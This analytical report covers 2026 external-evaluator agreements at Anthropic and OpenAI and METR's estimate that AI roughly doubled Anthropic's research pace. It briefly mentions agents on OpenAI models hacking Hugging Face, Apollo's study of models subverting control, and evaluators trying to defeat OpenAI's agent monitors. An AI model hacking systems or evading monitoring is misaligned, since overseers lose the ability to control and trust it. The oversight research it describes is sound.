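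An evaluator may also soften a report without any clause requiring it. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to stay two days but stayed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. An auditor whose contract allowed only two days would have worked from incomplete records. The researchers edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that their drafting and redactions reflected a worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Any auditor has a similar reason to soften a report if the company can refuse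 the next audit.

METR proposed its own terms on 14 October. According to Reuters' summary, developers would allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. An October proposal by METR quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also calls for evaluators to have, ideally, about the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee who studies similar questions. With that access, an auditor of research speed could search the job records directly and would be more likely to notice a missing batch. Otherwise, the auditor would have to ask the company for each file and might never learn what else existed.

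The call for prompt publication may conflict with one of OpenAI's principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could exploit before it is fixed. But there is nothing to fix when an auditor finds that research has doubled in speed, so an acceleration auditor should probably agree to a delay only for checking facts and confidential details.

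### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms it had agreed on with METR, as part of a system with three levels of access. Reuters describes them as follows.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None named |
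| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information, and its models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents, or company practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

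Excluding customer data would hardly affect an acceleration auditor, since the research records are kept elsewhere. Excluding architecture would be a bigger problem. The auditor could still calculate algorithmic efficiency from compute figures, but to compare an old and a new training method by rerunning them side by side, they would have to see the design or have the company's staff do the rerun.

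Readers may also be unable to check a finding even when the company can't veto it. Anthropic could leave METR's conclusion unchanged but remove the numbers behind it, as it did with most of the evidence METR found most informative in the acceleration study. The evaluator's right to object in public helps, because readers then know that it wanted to show them more.

The first tier is closer to ordinary consulting. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Companies may reasonably want to build trust before giving full access, but an evaluator who hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason not to offend the company that decides. Anthropic was still working out terms with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with others, including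 Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, training data, copies of models saved at different points in training, and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which AI companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls.

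The largest announced team comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who run them. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them and whether anyone would notice, and Apollo will publish two reports. *Mother Jones* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Intellectual property alone could cover most of what an auditor measuring research acceleration would request, because records of research progress may show which methods worked.

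METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in a single training run. The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. METR already knew those systems because one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat them, according to METR's *Updates*.

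Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

None of these terms matches the "employee-like access" that Altman pledged on 12 September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack. Employees learn a lot about a company from such messages. An acceleration auditor could find researchers there complaining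 that agents keep breaking their experiments, or celebrating that a job no longer takes a month. thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has already discussed an eight-week or so follow-up with Transluce for early 2027, with broader access. A short pilot is a sensible way to begin, and OpenAI is giving the assessors access to material that outsiders have rarely seen. But what it agreed to in November falls well short of Altman's pledge, which had no such limits.

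### Interviews and attestation

Apollo may speak with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more employees. Even so, these terms are stricter than METR's at Anthropic in 2025, when METR could contact staff privately. An employee may decide not to report an awkward fact if their employer will know about the meeting.

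According to Apollo's summary of the agreement, which thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an acceleration auditor worked under this clause and a researcher told them that her team discards half the code its agents write. The auditor could look for deleted code in the company's records and publish the claim if the records confirmed it. If the team had kept no trace of the discarded code, the auditor would have to ask the company to attest to the claim, even though it undermines the company's own productivity figures. If the company refused, the public would learn that it had declined to attest to a claim, but probably not what the claim was.

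The clause has advantages, since one employee's remark may be mistaken or true of only one team, and a formal attestation gives the public a statement the company is answerable for. But the clause also lets OpenAI decide what happens to any statement that has no written record. For METR's 2025 checklist, by contrast, Anthropic gave its official answers first, and METR then used private interviews to look for contradictions. This approach seems better suited to research productivity, since staff often know things about their work that nobody has written down.

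OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

### Which agreements cover research speed

Most of the agreements concern the safety of models and how well they follow their developers' intentions.

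| Arrangement | Subject | Covers research speed? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, May and November 2026 | The sections on automated research | Yes, through Anthropic's own argument |
| METR's study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Acceleration of AI research | Yes, through internal data and interviews |
| METR's third-tier access at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not named as a subject |
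| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | No |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| METR's pilot at four companies | Risk of AI agents running without permission | Only as background |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run; monitoring | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | No |
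| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | No |

Both arrangements that clearly cover research speed are therefore between METR and Anthropic. In the May review, METR worked from a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. This gave METR a better basis for assessing the report than other readers had.

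None of the four groups at OpenAI has a mandate to check the company's claim to have built an automated research intern. METR's team may see useful evidence in the training run it examines, but its job is to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI could change this by adding research productivity to the scope of one of the existing assessments and giving the evaluators the task logs and compute records they would need.

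Less is public about the other large developers. Google and Meta gave METR information about trends in their progress for the early 2026 pilot, but METR's account of the pilot doesn't mention evaluators working inside either company. METR's *Featured Research* names xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens for its work. This suggests that METR could use xAI's models, which is much more limited access than reading the company's internal records. METR tentatively planned a process similar to the four-company pilot for late 2026.

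## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In spring 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models could not yet automate research and found the evidence in the company's report too weak to support it. From August METR had access to much of Anthropic's internal data, and in November it published its own estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving.

### The May review

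In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It said Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so the model was far from automating AI research as a whole. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early indicator of automation in every other field.

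Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer informative because its models had reached the top of the scale, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on material from Anthropic that other readers did not have: the survey questions, an account of the company's follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal critique of the risk report, and some results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

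The survey's wording limited what its results could show. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The survey also opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a higher safety level applied, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

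Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had no reason to think the company put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It wrote a second version of the review without the objection about the missing answer, because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

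METR also thought Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation of research. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could still go far faster, with many of the same dangers.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Public use provides evidence only about released models, so an outsider assessing a model used only internally would have had little beyond the survey.

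Anthropic could have vetoed the review, a right that METR wanted to remove from later agreements. The company redacted nothing. METR recommended better surveys and suggested that Anthropic also report harder evidence, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on research inputs.

### Eleven weeks with the internal data

METR's second project ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR aimed to determine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff.

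Anthropic supplied nearly every kind of record an acceleration auditor would want. METR's list, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- training compute, headcount, and which staff members deserved credit for which advances
- code counts, agent spending, and surveys of self-reported uplift by team
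- internal analyses of acceleration, and forecasts for a future model.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic agreed beforehand on a wide range of topics that excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Brinsa notes that METR worked entirely from records and interviews. METR could therefore question how Anthropic had scored a model but could not rerun the tests.

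Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. The check would have been useful because a company that moves compute from safety research to capabilities research can improve its models faster without any help from AI.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. They met with METR often, gathered data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. A team this small could hardly have made sense of a frontier lab's records in eleven weeks without their help, but METR therefore depended on Anthropic's staff to find and explain the relevant data.

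METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Estimating the growth rate

The main public evidence of acceleration is the growth of the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Assuming that scores rose at one steady rate until October 2025 and at a higher steady rate afterwards, METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also writes, in a passage quoted in NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the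 two years before.

Most of METR's staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this range on their judgement of all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

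The statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. An index has to turn percentages into a scale of ability, and going from 80% to 90% on a test is a bigger achievement if the remaining tasks are much harder than the rest. Changing this assumption moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks don't rule out a very small acceleration.

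Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading figure. METR could not determine which explanation is right.

### A jump or a new trend

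A single unusually good model near the end of the series can look like an acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could have been such a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon afterwards, it calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old AECI trend and Opus 4.7 only about 1 point above it. The old trend was about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it, but that lead doesn't mean the next five months will also bring more progress than usual.

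The unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Their scores continued the faster growth, which is hard to explain by a single outlier model in the spring.

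Three models is still a small sample, and Anthropic could have chosen to train them on skills that the benchmarks cover. METR could not rule this out by testing the models itself. But METR had expected a different result, which makes confirmation bias less likely. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report's opening, gives METR's reason for expecting otherwise. Research usually yields diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on adding compute, so a large acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input.

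### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. Compute may still have contributed a lot to Anthropic's progress. If a lab quadruples its training compute every year, the extra compute improves its models by a similar amount each year. Compute could explain faster improvement only if the lab began to multiply it by, say, six each year.

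This finding is probably among the more reliable ones because METR saw Anthropic's compute records, although the public can't check the figures. METR's conclusions about training runs don't cover other kinds of compute, so they are compatible with Tadepalli's objection that Anthropic's researchers may have achieved more because they had more compute for experiments.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

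METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, other causes contributed 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and without AI the models would have improved 1.18 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61.

| Total acceleration | Without AI, if AI caused 80% of the excess | Factor due to AI | Without AI, if AI caused 50% of the excess | Factor due to AI |
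|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

AI could have sped up Anthropic's progress by anything from 13% to 114%, given METR's range for the total and an AI share that METR would probably not rule out. The 80% is also a subjective estimate for October, while the 1.9 covers a whole year. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share over the full year was presumably lower.

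Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one researcher called hiring probably the biggest factor. Another said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Both may be right, and the two effects are hard to separate because new hires also get the AI tools.

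The autumn polls, in which staff claimed a 12-fold gain in productivity, suggest a much larger effect, but METR gave them little weight. Brinsa describes them as informal Slack polls with emoji votes, and Infobae reports METR's point that speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

Greenblatt's rough model raises labour to the power 0.55. If every researcher really did 12 times as much and compute stayed fixed, progress would be 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. That is above the top of METR's range, so either the staff overestimated their gains or the model is wrong. To get the factor of 1.61 calculated above, researchers would need to be only about 2.4 times as productive, which is close to the uplift of about 2.5 that Kwa inferred from merged code in his analysis for METR. The agreement is reassuring, though Kwa wrote in July and both calculations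 rest on rough assumptions.

Doubts about such self-reports predate METR's study. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this could be literally true only if Anthropic were indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. By the same test, the 12-fold claim looks even less plausible as a measure of overall output.

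METR still considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This evidence is imprecise, so it is probably also consistent with quite a few other speedups.

### Bottlenecks

Anthropic's acceleration could fade if the company runs short of something that AI can't supply. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no sign of a significant one in the next 12 months. Its view of several of these areas changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

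People still mostly run the research at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that it soon might. METR therefore sees a significant risk that more capable models will speed up the research further.

Others have extended the trend much further than METR did. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. These forecasts depend heavily on there being no bottleneck, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of that question. Failing to find a bottleneck in eleven weeks is also rather weak evidence that there is none, since one may show up only once everything else has sped up. In the example of the 100-day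 project, nobody would notice that waiting for training runs was the constraint while coding still took 20 days.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

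METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings relied on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data it had supplied, so the list above comes from a summary. METR found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing their contents.

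Suppose METR saw that one part of Anthropic's training had become much more efficient since the spring. It could say publicly that it had seen estimates of algorithmic progress and that they mattered to its conclusion, but it could not publish the size of the gain or explain how it weighed the gain against the benchmark scores. A reader who thought METR gave the evidence too much weight would have no way to argue that.

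METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Other experts might have combined it differently, so the lack of public access matters more than it would if the evidence clearly supported one conclusion. METR acknowledges that the report does not make its evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

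thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but the numbers give only limited support. METR's overall figure of about 2 is almost the same as its benchmark result of 1.9. The redacted evidence could have convinced METR that the benchmark trend was real, or it could have contained strong signs in both directions that roughly offset each other. An outsider can't tell which.

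METR has good reasons to be careful, since its reputation depends on the assessment being right. It also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A second evaluator with the same access would at least let readers see whether two teams reached similar conclusions from the hidden data.

### Reasons the estimate could be too low or too high

In the summary reprinted by uncutnews.ch, METR gives several reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, which an average over the past year would partly hide. Progress could speed up further if AI takes over more research tasks. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

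METR may instead have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI developers can train models on such tasks more easily than on open-ended ones, so a model could improve quickly on benchmarks but much less at tasks such as choosing a research direction. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer difficult tasks to distinguish the newest models.

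The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR notes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would be 1.9/1.25, or about 1.5. The models would have improved just as much in the past year, but more of the apparent acceleration would be a return to the normal rate.

METR also says it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. A wave of hiring, for instance, can produce a real acceleration that doesn't last, because the company can't keep doubling its staff. This possible error seems to matter more for forecasts than for the estimate of the past year, which includes acceleration from any cause.

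Outside critics mostly add to these doubts. Naam raises the same concern about checkable tasks when he compares benchmarks with real work, although he had little data from Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. This was a forecast rather than a criticism of METR's method, but its upper end matches the lower figure that METR would not find surprising. The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up seems fairly good, but the evidence that it has doubled is much weaker.

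### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published several estimates before METR did. Some appeared in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its new models.

| Source | Estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Well short of" double |
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Significant, but less than double |
| Private risk report, August 2026 | Just under double, possibly more |
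| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's benchmark estimate, November 2026 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR's benchmark figure is 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku card, because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. Part of the increase between April and November therefore comes from better data, and the rise doesn't prove that research kept speeding up over that period. An outsider relying on public models would have missed the difference between the two figures.

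The August risk report is harder to judge. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", but Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

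Anthropic's sentence may still have been true. It compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's headline figure compares it with the past. By METR's central numbers for October, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.61, well below two. But few readers would have made this distinction, and Anthropic knew in August that the true factor might exceed two. METR's criticism seems fair because the public version left readers more confident in a lower number than the company was.

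The review of the August report by METR also left open whether the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that automated research is plausibly the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs.

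In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment, did not see the unredacted report, and presents the view as her own.

The second condition is easy to meet if AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because the policy requires only a plausible link. Whether the first is met is less clear, because METR's overall judgement is right at the threshold and its benchmark estimate is slightly below it. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period when it suspects progress was slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 10% higher than that average, METR's estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.8.

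However, Anthropic meets the condition if it expects a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. A company that estimates its speed-up at just under two and sees no bottleneck ahead would have some trouble arguing that it expects to stay below two. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, although METR's published figures don't establish it. Most of the evidence that could settle the question, such as the forecasts for future models, is redacted.

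Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, responded on the day METR published its report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

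McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against the policy. To answer Cotra, Anthropic would have to name in that analysis the earlier period it counts as its fastest and give the growth rate it expects from the models it is training now.

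## How productivity data can reveal algorithmic secrets

Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. The clearest example is an *algorithmic secret*, unpublished knowledge of a training method that lets a developer get more capability from the same computing power. METR's report covered the pace of research rather than training methods, but a competitor can sometimes infer a training method from a productivity figure.

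### What a method is worth

Copying a finished model requires stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a company can watch its network for transfers of that size. A method, by contrast, can be short enough to say aloud. For example, the idea behind reasoning models is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and to reward it when the answer is right. Making this work takes a lot more knowledge, but a good team that knows the idea works can find much of the rest by itself. An employee who moves to a rival takes such ideas along without copying a file. Methods also stay useful longer than stolen weights, which go out of date, because the new owner can use them to improve every model it trains.

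Public estimates cover the combined value of many methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times the compute to keep up (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). If the leader's training run costs $1 billion, the lagging lab would have to spend about $1.8 billion more for the same result. Some of those methods were public, so the secret ones are worth less than this, but the estimate predates the faster progress of 2026.

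### From a number to a method

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so anyone who knows a company's effective and physical compute can calculate its algorithmic efficiency. They may not need the company's own figure for physical compute, because they can roughly estimate it from chip purchases and data centres' power supply.

Anyone can do a crude version of this calculation with METR's public findings. Anthropic's benchmark scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, while its training compute is not growing any faster. If compute accounted for half of the earlier progress, it still contributes 0.5 of the original rate, so the contribution from everything else must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8 times as fast. The half is a guess, "everything else" includes better data as well as better methods, and benchmark points may not track effective compute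 evenly. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, METR says its full analysis estimated how much compute, data and algorithmic progress each contributed to the acceleration. A competitor would learn far more from that split than from the overall acceleration.

A jump in a data series shows roughly when a method came into use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The labs had announced those models, so researchers could match the acceleration to a known cause. If the method were secret, rivals would have only a date, but they could try to identify the method by looking at whom the company had hired shortly before, or which subjects its researchers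 had stopped publishing on.

A breakdown of a company's progress by source shows rivals where to look for similar gains. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, METR received separate histories for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as figures on compute utilisation (how much of the chips' capacity a run uses), inference efficiency (how cheaply a finished model runs) and data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data). A rival that learned that data efficiency explained most of a year's gain could move its researchers off other problems. METR also saw which staff members Anthropic credited with its progress, and another company could use those names to decide whom to recruit.

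A company can reveal an algorithmic secret by answering a yes-or-no question. For its early 2026 report on four AI companies, METR asked each whether its models had architectures that let them reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, instead of English. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, all four said no. If one had said yes, its rivals would have learned that an approach they might have dismissed was good enough to use. If it had refused to answer, they would have learned nearly as much once the other companies had replied.

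Secrets can also leak through the auditor. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The Indian Express reports that METR understands the names it received for Anthropic's unreleased models, such as "Model 3", to be different from the ones Anthropic uses internally. This small precaution would make it harder for anyone who stole METR's notes to connect them with gossip about a particular project.

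### An invented example

Every quarter, a hypothetical lab called Northgate publishes the effective compute of its best model and the physical compute used to train it, both relative to the first quarter. A competitor divides the effective compute by the physical compute to get the last column.

| Quarter | Effective compute | Training compute | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
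| 2 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Northgate's efficiency rose by about a tenth per quarter and then doubled. The competitor now knows that Northgate began using something in the fourth quarter that roughly halves the compute needed for a given result.

Northgate's auditor then publishes a report that includes a harmless-looking detail, that pretraining needed 10% less compute in the fourth quarter than in the third. The competitor has heard from a former employee that Northgate used to split its compute evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model that took 100 units with the old methods, 50 for each stage, now takes 50 in total. Pretraining still needs 45 of them, which leaves 5 for reinforcement learning, so that stage has become ten times as efficient.

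The competitor has a list of 30 ideas it could test, at $10 million each. Only four concern reinforcement learning, so testing just those would cost $40 million instead of $300 million. The auditor's report also quotes an engineer who is glad that people no longer have to grade the model's practice answers. One of the four ideas would explain that change, so the competitor tests it first.

Nobody at Northgate described the method, and each disclosure looked harmless on its own. Real data would be noisier, and several small improvements might arrive in the same quarter. Still, a company that reviews each sentence of an audit separately could easily miss what the sentences reveal together.

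### Are the most informative records the most sensitive?

The table ranks the records an auditor might request, starting with the most sensitive. The ratings are rough judgements. "Usefulness" means how much a record would help an auditor measure acceleration and its causes.

| Record | Sensitivity | Usefulness | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and descriptions of methods | Very high | Moderate | How to copy the gain |
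| Efficiency by training stage | Very high | Very high | Where the gain lies and how big it is |
| Raw logs of autonomous work | Very high | High | What the lab tried, including what failed |
| Credit for advances by staff member | High | High | Whom to hire |
| Training compute by model | High | High | Efficiency, by division |
| Forecasts for the next model | High | Moderate | What to expect, and when |
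| Experiment compute | Moderate | High | How much the lab spends on testing ideas |
| Scores of unreleased models | Moderate until release | High | How far ahead the lab is |
| Total headcount | Low | Moderate | Little |
| Merged code and agent spending | Low | Low to moderate | How heavily the lab uses AI |
| Staff surveys | Low | Low | What staff believe |

The most informative records do tend to be the most sensitive. METR could discuss the Slack polls in public but gave them little weight. Anthropic had the same problem explaining the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's ability. Based on interviews with the people responsible, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

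METR's Frontier Risk Report kept most of its important evidence after redaction, while the acceleration study lost most of it. METR was the evaluator in both cases, so the subject probably explains much of the difference. An auditor can describe a weakness in a company's monitoring without revealing how the company trains models, but can't easily explain why models are improving faster without discussing training. Anthropic was also closer to selling shares by November, which may have made it more cautious.

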